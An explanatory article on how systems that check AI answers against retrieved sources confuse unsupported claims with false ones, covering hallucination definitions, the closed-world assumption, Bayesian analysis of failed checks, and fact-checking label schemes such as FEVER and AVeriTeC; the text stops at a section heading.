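# Unsupported Claims and False Claims in AI Systems That Check Their Answers Against Sources

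## What it means for a claim to be unsupported, and what it means for it to be false

Many AI systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and composing an answer from the results. Some then check each statement in the answer against the documents and label it accordingly. A statement is unsupported if the documents examined neither back it nor contradict it. It is false if it misdescribes the world. A statement can therefore be unsupported but true, or backed by a document but false. Researchers and software companies often treat the two properties as the same, partly because the usual vocabulary ("hallucination", "grounded", "faithful") covers both.

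### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The standard design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model receives retrieved passages along with the user's question. The system first turns the question into one or more search queries. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including rewording the question, splitting it into sub-questions, and generating a hypothetical answer to search with. It then sends the queries to an evidence store, the documents or records it may search, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or a bibliographic database.

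Developers usually cut the stored documents into short passages beforehand. In the typical search that *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes, the system converts the query into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its content), compares it with the vectors of the stored passages, and picks the few most similar ones. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) re-ranks its search results and passes on five passages per question. The language model then generates an answer from the question and these passages. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG does not by itself link an answer to its sources, so the system needs additional components to show which passage supports which sentence.

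The last step is the check, which not every system performs. An extractor breaks the answer into claims, which are single checkable statements, and a judge compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. The judge is usually a model but may be a person. In the five-passage pipeline, the judge worked from the saved answers and passages without running a new search, so anything the original search had missed was still missing.

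A verdict of "unsupported" can thus have several causes. The store may hold no evidence about the claim. (A store's coverage is the share of relevant true claims for which it holds supporting evidence.) The search may also fail to find evidence that is in the store, which is called a retrieval miss. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) notes that no retriever is guaranteed to return every relevant passage. Finally, the judge may misread a passage that settles the question. The claim may be true in all of these cases.

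### Three relations between evidence and a claim

R is the evidence examined, usually the retrieved passages, and c is the claim. The symbol ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not".

- R ⊨ c: the evidence supports the claim. In every situation in which all of R is true, c is true as well.
- R ⊨ ¬c: the evidence contradicts the claim. In every situation in which all of R is true, c is false. Some papers call such a claim "refuted".
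- R ⊭ c and R ⊭ ¬c: the claim is unsupported. All of R could be true with c true, and all of R could be true with c false.

Working definitions are looser than this. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same symbols, but defines R ⊨ c as "R provides sufficient evidence for c" and counts a direct conflict with a stated fact as a contradiction, without requiring a formal proof.

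A claim c is unsupported by evidence R when R does not entail c (R ⊭ c), and contradicted when R entails its negation (R ⊨ ¬c). Lack of support is the strictly weaker condition. It requires only one possible situation in which the evidence is true and the claim false, while contradiction requires the claim to be false in every situation in which the evidence is true. As long as R does not contradict itself, contradiction therefore implies lack of support, but lack of support does not imply contradiction. Suppose R is the single sentence "The Lyon office is near the railway station" and c is "The Lyon office opened in 2019". R is equally compatible with an opening in 2019 and one in 2020, so it entails neither c nor ¬c. Anyone who concludes that c is false is also assuming that the evidence store would have contained c if c were true. Logicians call the general form of this premise the closed-world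 assumption.

Whether a claim is supported also depends on what R contains. Adding a passage that reads "The Lyon office opened in March 2019" would change the claim from unsupported to supported without changing whether it is true.

In practice, evidence can both support and contradict a claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) gives the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives the number as 40,625, and another gives it as 40,627. A judge assessing each revision separately would find the claim both supported and contradicted. Designers of checking systems disagree about which verdict to return in such cases.

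### Support crossed with truth

All three relations are between a claim and some chosen text, while truth depends on how the claim compares with the world. Each relation can hold whether the claim is true or false, which gives six possible combinations. The table gives an example of each, using an invented company, its document store, and the claim c that the company's Lyon office opened in 2019.

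| Relation to the evidence examined | c is true: the office opened in 2019 | c is false: the office opened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (R ⊨ c) | The annual report gives the opening date as March 2019. | An outdated office directory gives 2019. Building work overran, and nobody corrected the entry. |
| Contradicted (R ⊨ ¬c) | A typing error in the annual report gives the year as 2016. | The annual report gives the opening date as February 2020. |
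| Unsupported (neither) | The search returns only the office's address and a staff list. | The search returns only the office's address and a staff list. |

The two cells in the bottom row are identical, so a judge who sees only the address and the staff list cannot tell which column applies, however capable the judge is. In the other rows the evidence favors one column, but in two of the four cells it favors the wrong one.

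False claims with support also occur outside invented companies. A New York Times article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place. A day later Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of its search results, listed Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the win. The blog post fully supported this false claim. Jenkins and Cardei give a similar warning about their own method, under the heading "Inclusion is not truth". The method offers a statistical guarantee that the passages shown to a reviewer include at least one that supports the claim, provided that the search fetched one.

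The opposite combination, true but unsupported, may be far more common. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a test by Oumi, a start-up that builds models for checking claims. Oumi asked Google factual questions with known answers and assessed 1,609 AI Overviews from early 2026. About 39% gave the right answer and cited sources that supported every claim. Another 52% gave the right answer but contained at least one claim that the cited sources did not support, and 9% gave a wrong answer. Oumi's "unsupported" claims include those that the sources contradict.

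These figures do not fill in the six cells, because Oumi judged correctness only for the answer to the question asked, but judged support for every claim in the overview. An overview among the 52% may combine a correct answer with another claim that is false, or with one that is true but missing from its sources. Google objected that the test questions, which come from OpenAI's SimpleQA set, contain errors and do not resemble real searches. Errors in the answer key would change the share of wrong answers, but would barely affect the finding that many overviews contain claims their cited sources do not support.

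### "Hallucination" and other words that change meaning

Such faults are usually called hallucinations. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that summarise news articles and counted as a hallucination any part of a summary that the article did not support, whether true or false. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. One news article in the study reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summary that referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" contained an intrinsic hallucination, because it recombined words from the article into something the article did not confirm. Another summary contained an extrinsic hallucination, because it dated the election to 2016, a year the article never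 gave. The date was correct, and Maynez and colleagues called correct additions "factual hallucinations".

In their human evaluation, annotators read 500 BBC articles and marked hallucinations in 73% to 79% of the summaries from four systems, and in 77% of the one-sentence introductions that BBC journalists had written for the same articles. The researchers assumed, without checking, that the journalists' sentences were true. Over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The systems date from 2020 or earlier, so their error rate is only of historical interest. Still, the systems and the journalists went beyond the articles about equally often, while their accuracy seems to have differed greatly, so a reader could not have used the rate of unsupported statements to decide which group to believe.

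Later authors kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but moved the boundary between them. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) defines intrinsic output as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic output as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. This is now the common reading, in which intrinsic output corresponds to R ⊨ ¬c and extrinsic output to the unsupported case. It also makes the phrase about Sadiq Khan extrinsic if the article neither confirms nor rules out what the phrase says about his past.

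*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models that shares three authors with the survey, changed the definitions again. In *HalluLens*, extrinsic output is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic output contradicts the text supplied with the question or lacks support in it. Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factual error. A model whose training data end in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was false by the end of 2024, but they do not class it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers "Paris", they class the answer as a hallucination even though it is true.

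*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is close to the Merriam-Webster definition quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also acknowledge a rival definition, under which a hallucination is output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt.

Suppose a system correctly says that the Lyon office opened in 2019, but the retrieved passages contain only an address. This is an extrinsic hallucination under the definitions of Maynez and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic one under the definition in *HalluLens*, and not a hallucination under that of Kalai and colleagues. It would count as hallucinated in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of answers in which human annotators marked the faults. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with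 Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) notes that RAGTruth's criterion can include factually correct statements. Readers therefore cannot compare hallucination rates from two papers without checking how each defines hallucination.

"Faithful" is somewhat steadier. It usually means consistent with the source, while "factual" means consistent with the world. But Ji and colleagues cite work that takes the source itself as the standard of fact, and then the two words coincide. Valjakka and colleagues write the difference out as two tests for an answer:

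- The faithfulness test marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains any claim c with R ⊭ c.
- The factual-correctness test marks an answer as hallucinated if it contains any claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific factual claim that is untrue.

Both tests pass a correct answer with nothing added, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail added. If the reference reads "2019" and the system answers "March 2019", the first test fails the answer and the second passes it if March is right. Even the second test relies on the reference being correct. Because of the clause R ⊨ ¬c, it fails a true claim that an erroneous document contradicts, like the one in the table with the typing error.

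Product documentation blurs the terms further. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* defines ungrounded output as information that is "non-factual or inaccurate" relative to the source materials, which describes a lack of support in words normally used for falsehood. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares each sentence of an answer with texts that the customer supplies. A sentence is grounded only if the texts wholly entail it. All other sentences are ungrounded, whether the texts contradict them, as with one that gives 1975 as the year of Google's founding, or don't address them. The same page describes the resulting support score as an indication of the response's "overall accuracy".

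People who take "unsupported" to mean "false" reject true statements. At the invented company, an editor would strike a correct opening date from a brochure because the search had returned only an address and a staff list. Something similar happened when Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. According to the Miami Herald, the AI Overview answered that there were "no credible reports" of it, directly above a link to a news story about the death.

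The reverse mistake is to treat a false statement as one that merely lacks a source. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the supplied texts name Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*, but the answer being checked replaces DiCaprio with Brad Pitt. The service returns an empty list of citations for that sentence, just as it would for a true sentence about something the texts don't mention. A user who sees only the empty list may look for a source to add when they should delete the sentence.

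## When failing to find a claim counts as evidence against it

In logic, the assumption that an evidence store would contain a claim if it were true is a rule that the store's owner either adopts or rejects. In probability theory, the assumption can hold to different degrees, depending mainly on how often the check finds support for true claims.

### Closed and open worlds

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the rule the closed-world assumption. His example in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If he finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, he concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, he could not conclude either way, because the entry might be missing.

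Reiter's paper also contains a school database much like this one. The teachers are Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, the students are Xu, Yan and Zoe, and there are four entries:

- Ann teaches Xu.
- Ann teaches Yan.
- Ben teaches Yan.
- Cal teaches Zoe.

Suppose someone asks the database who does not teach Yan. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is Cal and Dee. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is an empty list, because Cal and Dee may both teach Yan without the database recording it. To get "Cal and Dee" in an open world, the school would have to enter negative facts too, such as "Cal does not teach Yan". Covering all twelve possible pairs of teacher and student would take eight more entries. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, and under the closed-world assumption nobody has to enter them. But the assumption, as Reiter writes, "presumes total knowledge about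 the domain being represented". If the school is unsure whether Ann teaches Zoe, it has no way to record the doubt, and anyone who queries the database will get a "no".

With K for the store and c for a simple claim (one without "not", "or" or "if"), the two rules differ only when K settles nothing:

- Closed world: if K ⊭ c, conclude ¬c.
- Open world: if K ⊭ c and K ⊭ ¬c, conclude that c is unknown.

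The condition K ⊭ c holds only if the store does not imply c, and a store may imply claims it does not list. In another of Reiter's examples, an inventory database includes the rule that Foobar Inc. supplies all widgets, but its table of suppliers has no row for Foobar. Someone who looked only at the table would wrongly conclude that Foobar does not supply widget w1.

Programs therefore need a way to establish that a claim does not follow from the store. The usual method is negation as failure, which the programming language Prolog uses. The program tries to prove c, and if every attempt fails, it treats c as false. Keith Clark showed in 1978 that this is sound if the stored statements are complete definitions, so that each "if" means "if and only if". In the school database, a person would then teach Yan if and only if that person is Ann or Ben. The method also requires the program to try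 every possible proof. A RAG system that retrieves the five most similar passages does not do this, so its failure to find support is weaker evidence against the claim than a failed proof in Prolog, even if the store is complete.

Applying the closed-world assumption to a store can also make it inconsistent. Suppose a store holds only "A or B". It implies neither A nor B, so the assumption adds both ¬A and ¬B, which together contradict "A or B". Ordinary documents contain many such statements. If a memo says that the Lyon office opened in either 2019 or 2020, a checker that makes this assumption will mark both "opened in 2019" and "opened in 2020" as false, which contradicts the memo.

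Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database. Such a database can contain plain facts and rules of the form "if X and Y, then Z", but no statements that offer a choice between two or more positive claims. A timetable or a staff list can easily take this form, but a news article or an annual report usually can't. In 1982, Jack Minker proposed a more cautious rule that would leave both A and B open in the example.

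### Completeness for part of a store

Many stores are complete on some subjects, though few are complete on all of them. Amihai Motro proposed in 1989 that databases carry statements about which of their parts are complete. In a 1996 paper, Alon Levy studied when a database with gaps can still give a complete answer. Suppose a company has a complete list of its engineers and a complete list of its Lyon staff. The names on both lists are then all of the company's engineers in Lyon. If the Lyon list has gaps, that conclusion doesn't follow, even if the list of engineers is complete.

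Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, survey the work that followed. They compare a store K with an ideal store Kⁱ that holds every true statement about the domain. For a pattern σ, such as "awards won by Marie Curie", σ(K) is the set of matching statements in the store. Two definitions follow:

- K is complete for σ if σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).
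- The recall of K for σ is |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|, the share of the true statements that the store holds.

Recall here means coverage for a single pattern. The survey's example store lists two awards for Curie. If she won 37, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. The same store lists eight people she advised. If a curator marks that list as complete, a program can conclude that she did not advise the physicist Louis de Broglie, whose name is not on it. The program still can't conclude anything from the absence of an award, because a person's entry can be complete on one subject but not on another.

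An airline's timetable is a good candidate for closure because the airline decides which flights to run and publishes the timetable to tell passengers about all of them. An encyclopedia's list of a person's jobs is a poor candidate because editors include only the jobs they know of and consider worth mentioning, and nobody certifies that the list is complete. It is also unclear what a complete list would contain, since unpaid internships and summer work may or may not count as jobs. Razniewski and colleagues raise this problem for hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk also counted as a hobby.

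Where nobody has stated that a list is complete, a program can try to guess whether it is. A common shortcut, the partial completeness assumption, is to assume that if a store gives at least one value for a property of a person, it gives them all. This works for birthplaces, because each person has only one, but it fails for Curie's citizenships, where the survey's example store lists Poland and omits Russia and France. Better guesses combine several signals, such as whether the list has stopped growing between editions and how long the person's Wikipedia article is. Razniewski and colleagues report an experiment on two large knowledge bases, YAGO and Wikidata, in which such a combination had an F1 score between 90% and 100% for nine of ten properties. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of complete lists found.) For the tenth property, spouses, the method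 could not reliably predict whether someone had more than the store listed.

Even a complete list justifies a "no" only if it covers the whole question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states this condition in terms of the question's scope, S(q), and the evidence's scope, S(E). The absence of an item justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that the evidence covers everything the question is about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A complete index of the conference's titles without that phrase justifies a "no". A complete index of the main track does not, because such a paper may have appeared in another track, and a list of the top 20 search results does not either.

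Min and colleagues tested whether language models follow this condition. They built 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. The two examples in each pair had the same question and the same facts, none of which supported a "yes". Only one example had complete evidence for the question, so its correct answer was "no", while the other's was "unknown". The table gives error rates for three models, first with a plain prompt and then with one that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

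| Model | Unjustified "no", plain prompt | Unjustified "no", rule and reasoning | Unnecessary "unknown", plain prompt | Unnecessary "unknown", rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 28% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

The models did worst when the evidence was incomplete and only the type of source indicated this. In the four prompt conditions that Min and colleagues compared in detail, no model correctly answered "unknown" in more than 28% of these cases. This is worrying for RAG, because a judge usually receives a small selection of the stored passages, and those passages may not indicate that they are only a selection. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced unjustified negatives but often produced more unnecessary abstentions. With that instruction, Qwen's rate of unjustified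 negatives fell to 13%, but it failed to give a justified "no" in 31% of cases. All three models are small, so larger ones may do better.

### How much a failed check lowers the probability

A store that is 95% complete is not closed, but the absence of a claim from it is still informative. To work out how informative, let p be the probability that the claim is true before anyone checks it. Let s be the chance that the check returns support if the claim is true, and f the chance that it returns support if the claim is false. (A false claim can pass because a document is wrong, as with the invented hot-dog championship, or because the judge makes a mistake.)

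The check can fail to find support in two ways:

- The claim is true and the check finds no support. The probability of this is p(1 − s).
- The claim is false and the check finds no support. The probability of this is (1 − p)(1 − f).

The sum of the two is the total probability of finding no support. Dividing the probability for true claims by this sum gives the probability that the claim is true after a failed check, which is an instance of Bayes' theorem:

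P(true | no support found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true (p = 0.9), and its check finds support for 60% of true claims (s = 0.6) and 5% of false ones (f = 0.05). The check finds no support for 360 true claims and 95 false ones, so about 79% of the 455 claims without support are true. If s is 0.98 instead, the check misses only 18 true claims, and about 16% of the 113 claims without support are true. A claim without support is therefore probably true in the first case and probably false in the second.

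The table gives the probability that an unsupported claim is true for other values of p and s, with f = 0.05 throughout.

| Probability before the check (p) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The more accurate a system's answers are, the less reason there is to read "unsupported" as "false". If 90% of its claims are true, the check has to find support for more than about 89% of the true claims before an unsupported claim is more likely false than true. If 99% are true, even a check that finds support for 98% of the true claims isn't good enough.

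The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

odds after the check = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Finding no support for a claim lowers the odds that it is true whenever s, the probability that the check finds support for a true claim, is greater than f, the probability that it finds support for a false one. If s equals f, finding no support leaves the odds unchanged.

In these calculations, "no support found" includes claims that the sources contradict. A checker that reports contradictions separately removes many false claims from the unsupported group, so the remaining claims are more likely to be true. Suppose, in the example with s = 0.6, the checker finds contradicting evidence for 50 of the 95 false claims and for none of the true ones. The unsupported group then has 360 true claims and 45 false ones, so 89% of its claims are true.

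The value of s depends on all three places where a check can go wrong. Ignoring true claims that the judge passes by mistake,

s = coverage × retrieval × recognition

Retrieval here is the chance that the search fetches evidence the store holds, and recognition is the chance that the judge then accepts it. Values of 0.8, 0.83 and 0.9 are each fairly high, but their product is only about 0.6. For the product to reach 0.98, three equal values would each have to be about 0.993.

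Coverage also sets the maximum value of s. With coverage of 0.8, even a perfect search and a perfect judge would raise s only to 0.8, and at p = 0.9 an unsupported claim would still be true about 65% of the time. Repeating the search would not help, because the documents don't contain the missing evidence. The operator of this checker would have to add documents before treating unsupported claims as probably false.

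An operator can estimate s by running the checker on claims known to be true and measuring the fraction it supports. The test claims should resemble the ones the system will check, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose half of a system's claims are about well-documented subjects, for which s = 0.98, and half are about obscure ones, for which s = 0.22. Unsupported claims are then true 16% of the time for the well-documented subjects and 88% of the time for the obscure ones, but using the average s of 0.6 would give 79% for both.

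### "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now"

People routinely draw conclusions from missing evidence, although logic textbooks often list this as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A typical textbook example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares it with "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects", which can be a good argument if researchers have run tests that would probably have revealed side effects. The paper measures the strength of the drug argument by using Bayes' theorem as above, with s as the sensitivity of the drug test and f as its false positive rate. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) describes the textbook examples, from this Bayesian view, as weak arguments rather than unsound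 ones.

The philosopher Douglas Walton connected such arguments to closed databases. In his example, retold by Hahn and colleagues, a passenger concludes that the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle does not stop at Hatfield because the timetable does not list Hatfield among the stops. Hahn and colleagues add that closure comes in degrees. If the organizer of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming", the strength of this as evidence that he is coming depends on how many colleagues have replied, from worthless if nobody has to conclusive if everyone has.

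In one of their experiments, 72 students rated how convincing such arguments were on a scale from 0 to 10. The arguments concerned a train timetable, a library catalog, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. How much the students trusted a missing entry depended on the source, so people do not apply a single rule to all missing evidence. In the library case, they gave 6.2 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalog did not list it as absent, but 4.0 to the argument that it was absent because the catalog did not list it as on the shelf. That would make sense if the students expected a catalog to record loans. The ratings do not show whether the students judged each source correctly.

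The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has examined what has to be true for such an inference to be reliable when the source is other people. A chapter of his takes its title from the thought behind it, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions. Written as premises, they give this argument:

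1. There is a source that I rely on for matters of this kind (source existence).
2. The source would find out and report it if the claim were true (reliable coverage).
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so (sufficient interval).
4. The source has not reported the claim (silence).
5. I would have come across the report if there had been one (receptivity).
6. So the claim is probably false.

Pedersen and Kallestrup combine source existence, reliable coverage and sufficient interval into a single "epistemic coverage condition". In a checking system, these three premises determine what the store covers, and receptivity corresponds to retrieval and recognition.

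The conditions of source existence and reliable coverage clearly hold for events that would certainly have been recorded. Writing in the Illinois Times, Goldberg gives the example that if he hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. Much of this confidence comes from the low prior probability of a collapse, which few people would believe in even before checking the news. He contrasts this with a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades because the friend thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the news had given it little attention. An important and well-documented subject can therefore be absent from the sources a person relies on.

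These two premises usually fail for obscure people. Nobody reports where a retired accountant worked in 1994, and waiting longer won't change that. If s is 0.1 for such claims, a failed check only lowers the probability from 0.90 to about 0.895. The premises also fail increasingly often for local affairs, because the number of local news outlets has fallen dramatically. Goldberg remarks that many people still expect the older level of coverage.

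When news is breaking, the sufficient interval may not have passed. News agencies will reliably report a major earthquake, but not in the first minute. The value of s for such a claim therefore rises with time, perhaps from 0.05 shortly after the event to 0.6 a few hours later and 0.98 the next day. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the probability that the claim is true despite a failed check would be 0.90 at first, 0.79 after a few hours and 0.16 the next day. For a checking system, the relevant time is when someone last updated the store, which may be long before the user asks. Chatbots that deny recent events may not be accounting for this gap.

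A person reading a one-page timetable can see that it doesn't mention Hatfield, but a system that searches millions of documents sees only what the search returned, so it can't directly observe that something is missing. *GroundEval* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with company records, accounts for this in its scoring. One of its questions is whether anyone wrote a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, for a particular escalation. An agent that correctly answers "no" gets full credit only if it also searched the places where the postmortem would have been, because a guess or a single empty result doesn't show that the records contain no postmortem.

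Receptivity is easiest to satisfy for major events, because many documents report them. If ten documents mention an event and the search has an independent 50% chance of fetching each, it will fetch at least one 99.9% of the time. If only one document mentions the event, the chance is 50%. This advantage disappears if the misses have a common cause, such as a misspelled name in the query or a search service that is down.

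Sources may also have reasons not to report a claim. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 people in Britain to read dialogues about a politician who ignored a yes-or-no question about a tax reform. Participants took the silence as evidence for the opposite of the answer the politician would have liked to give. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was an expert and when lying was illegal in the setting. Similarly, if a company's press releases do not mention a major award, the company probably did not win it. If they do not mention a product defect, that is only weak evidence against one, since the company might have kept quiet about it anyway.

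### The slogan about absence of evidence

The popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to rule out all of these inferences. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to an 1895 paper by the geologist Thomas Sheppard, who attributed it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. The two were writing about the movements of ancient glaciers. But two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land in question, and Bell replied that it would then have left traces in innumerable places, but hardly any had been found.

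As a general principle, the slogan is false. The essay collection Read the Sequences gives a short proof. Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible observation. The prior probability of H is a weighted average of its probabilities with and without the observation:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(¬E) × P(H | ¬E)

If finding support for a claim would make it more probable, failing to find support must make it less probable, at least slightly. The claim's probability before the search is a weighted average of its probabilities after each of the two possible results, so if one of those is higher than the average, the other must be lower.

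The effect is often tiny, which may explain why people still repeat the slogan. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that absence is strong evidence when finding something was very likely, and weak evidence otherwise. He wrote of the weak cases that "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". In one such case, scientists thought that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period because they had found no fossils of it in younger rocks. Someone caught a living one near South Africa in 1938. The fossil record is so patchy that the lack of later fossils should have counted for little. In the extreme case, absence is no evidence at all. Young and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small to detect from Earth. We would see nothing whether or not it existed, so s and f are both zero.

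Brewer accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out how treating an absence as evidence can guide research. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics began. Some argue for a late start because rocks they believe form only where plates move are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Few traces of any kind survive from so long ago, so on Sober's account the rocks' absence should carry little weight. Brewer replies that geologists are still right to treat it as evidence, because doing so leads them to ask useful questions, such as whether erosion would have destroyed the rocks. That is a good reason to investigate a hypothesis but hardly justifies believing it. A failed check can likewise prompt a search elsewhere even when it barely changes the probability that the claim is true.

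The slogan also works as an instruction to automated judges. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has language models write encyclopedia articles and checks their facts, includes it in the judge's prompt as a "critical rule". The judge may return "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, and must return "insufficient" if the evidence does not mention the subject. According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses the two verdicts and inflates the count of false claims. The rule is right for this purpose, because "refuted" describes how the evidence relates to the claim, and a judge that receives only a few passages has no value for s. A system that has one can apply the formula afterwards. With p = 0.9, f = 0.05 and s = 0.98, it could report both that it found no evidence about the claim and that the claim is probably false.

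## How many verdicts a checking system needs

The evidence may support a claim, contradict it, do both, or do neither. A system with two verdicts, usually "supported" and "not supported", has to give some of these four outcomes the same verdict. A third verdict lets it distinguish claims the evidence contradicts from claims the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and a fourth lets it report that the sources disagree.

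### FEVER and AVeriTeC

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), an early large dataset for training and testing fact-checking programs, used three verdicts. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators then labeled 185,445 claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

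The label "not enough information" meant only that an annotator had searched briefly and found nothing decisive. This is weaker than the official definition, which was that nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. The annotators worked from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, and their instructions advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia for 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit, and their results showed that the ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the available evidence. A missed sentence often does not change the label, because another sentence settles the claim. Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 examples and found only four wrong labels.

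The guidelines let annotators mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence was incompatible with it. A sentence that gives one birthplace refutes a claim that gives another, since a person has only one, but a sentence that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that he is a lawyer. Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer did not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Annotators were to choose "not enough information" for that claim without more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

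*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses the same example but allows the opposite verdict. Its dataset contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated, with evidence from the open web. If annotators found no evidence for or against a claim, they normally had to choose "not enough evidence", even if the original fact-checkers had called the claim false. But they could choose "refuted" if the evidence made the claim extremely unlikely. The Shakira claim could be refuted this way because so much information about her is available that a connection to Canada would probably have turned up.

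Two other examples in the guidelines show when this reasoning does not apply. One claim was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. The right label was "not enough evidence", because records of an earlier curfew might not be online. Another claim was that India's government had announced an internet shutdown. Annotators were supposed to choose "refuted" if they could find the government's other announcements but none about a shutdown. But the relevant channels did not publish in English, so the annotators had to choose "not enough evidence".

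These are Goldberg's conditions of reliable coverage and receptivity, applied by hand. The resulting verdicts are probably closer to the truth than FEVER's, but a reader who sees "refuted" cannot tell whether a source contradicts the claim or an annotator inferred that it is false because the sources don't mention it. A checker can avoid this by using "refuted" only for contradictions and reporting such inferences separately.

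AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are accurate but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only run unopposed. The evidence fully supports the claim about Alice, which misleads by omission, so this label does not correspond exactly to the outcome "both".

The label is also hard to apply. The baseline program of Schlichtkrull and colleagues used it whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support a claim and another seemed to refute it. Even when the program was given the annotators' own evidence, only about 10% of the claims it labeled this way were labeled correctly. It often treated added context as a contradiction. Developers who measure only overall accuracy have little reason to fix this, because fewer than 15% of the claims in the development set carry either of the two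 rarer labels. Since 61% are refuted, a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%, higher than several of the systems in *ClaimCheck* (2025), whose accuracies range from 42% to 75%.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

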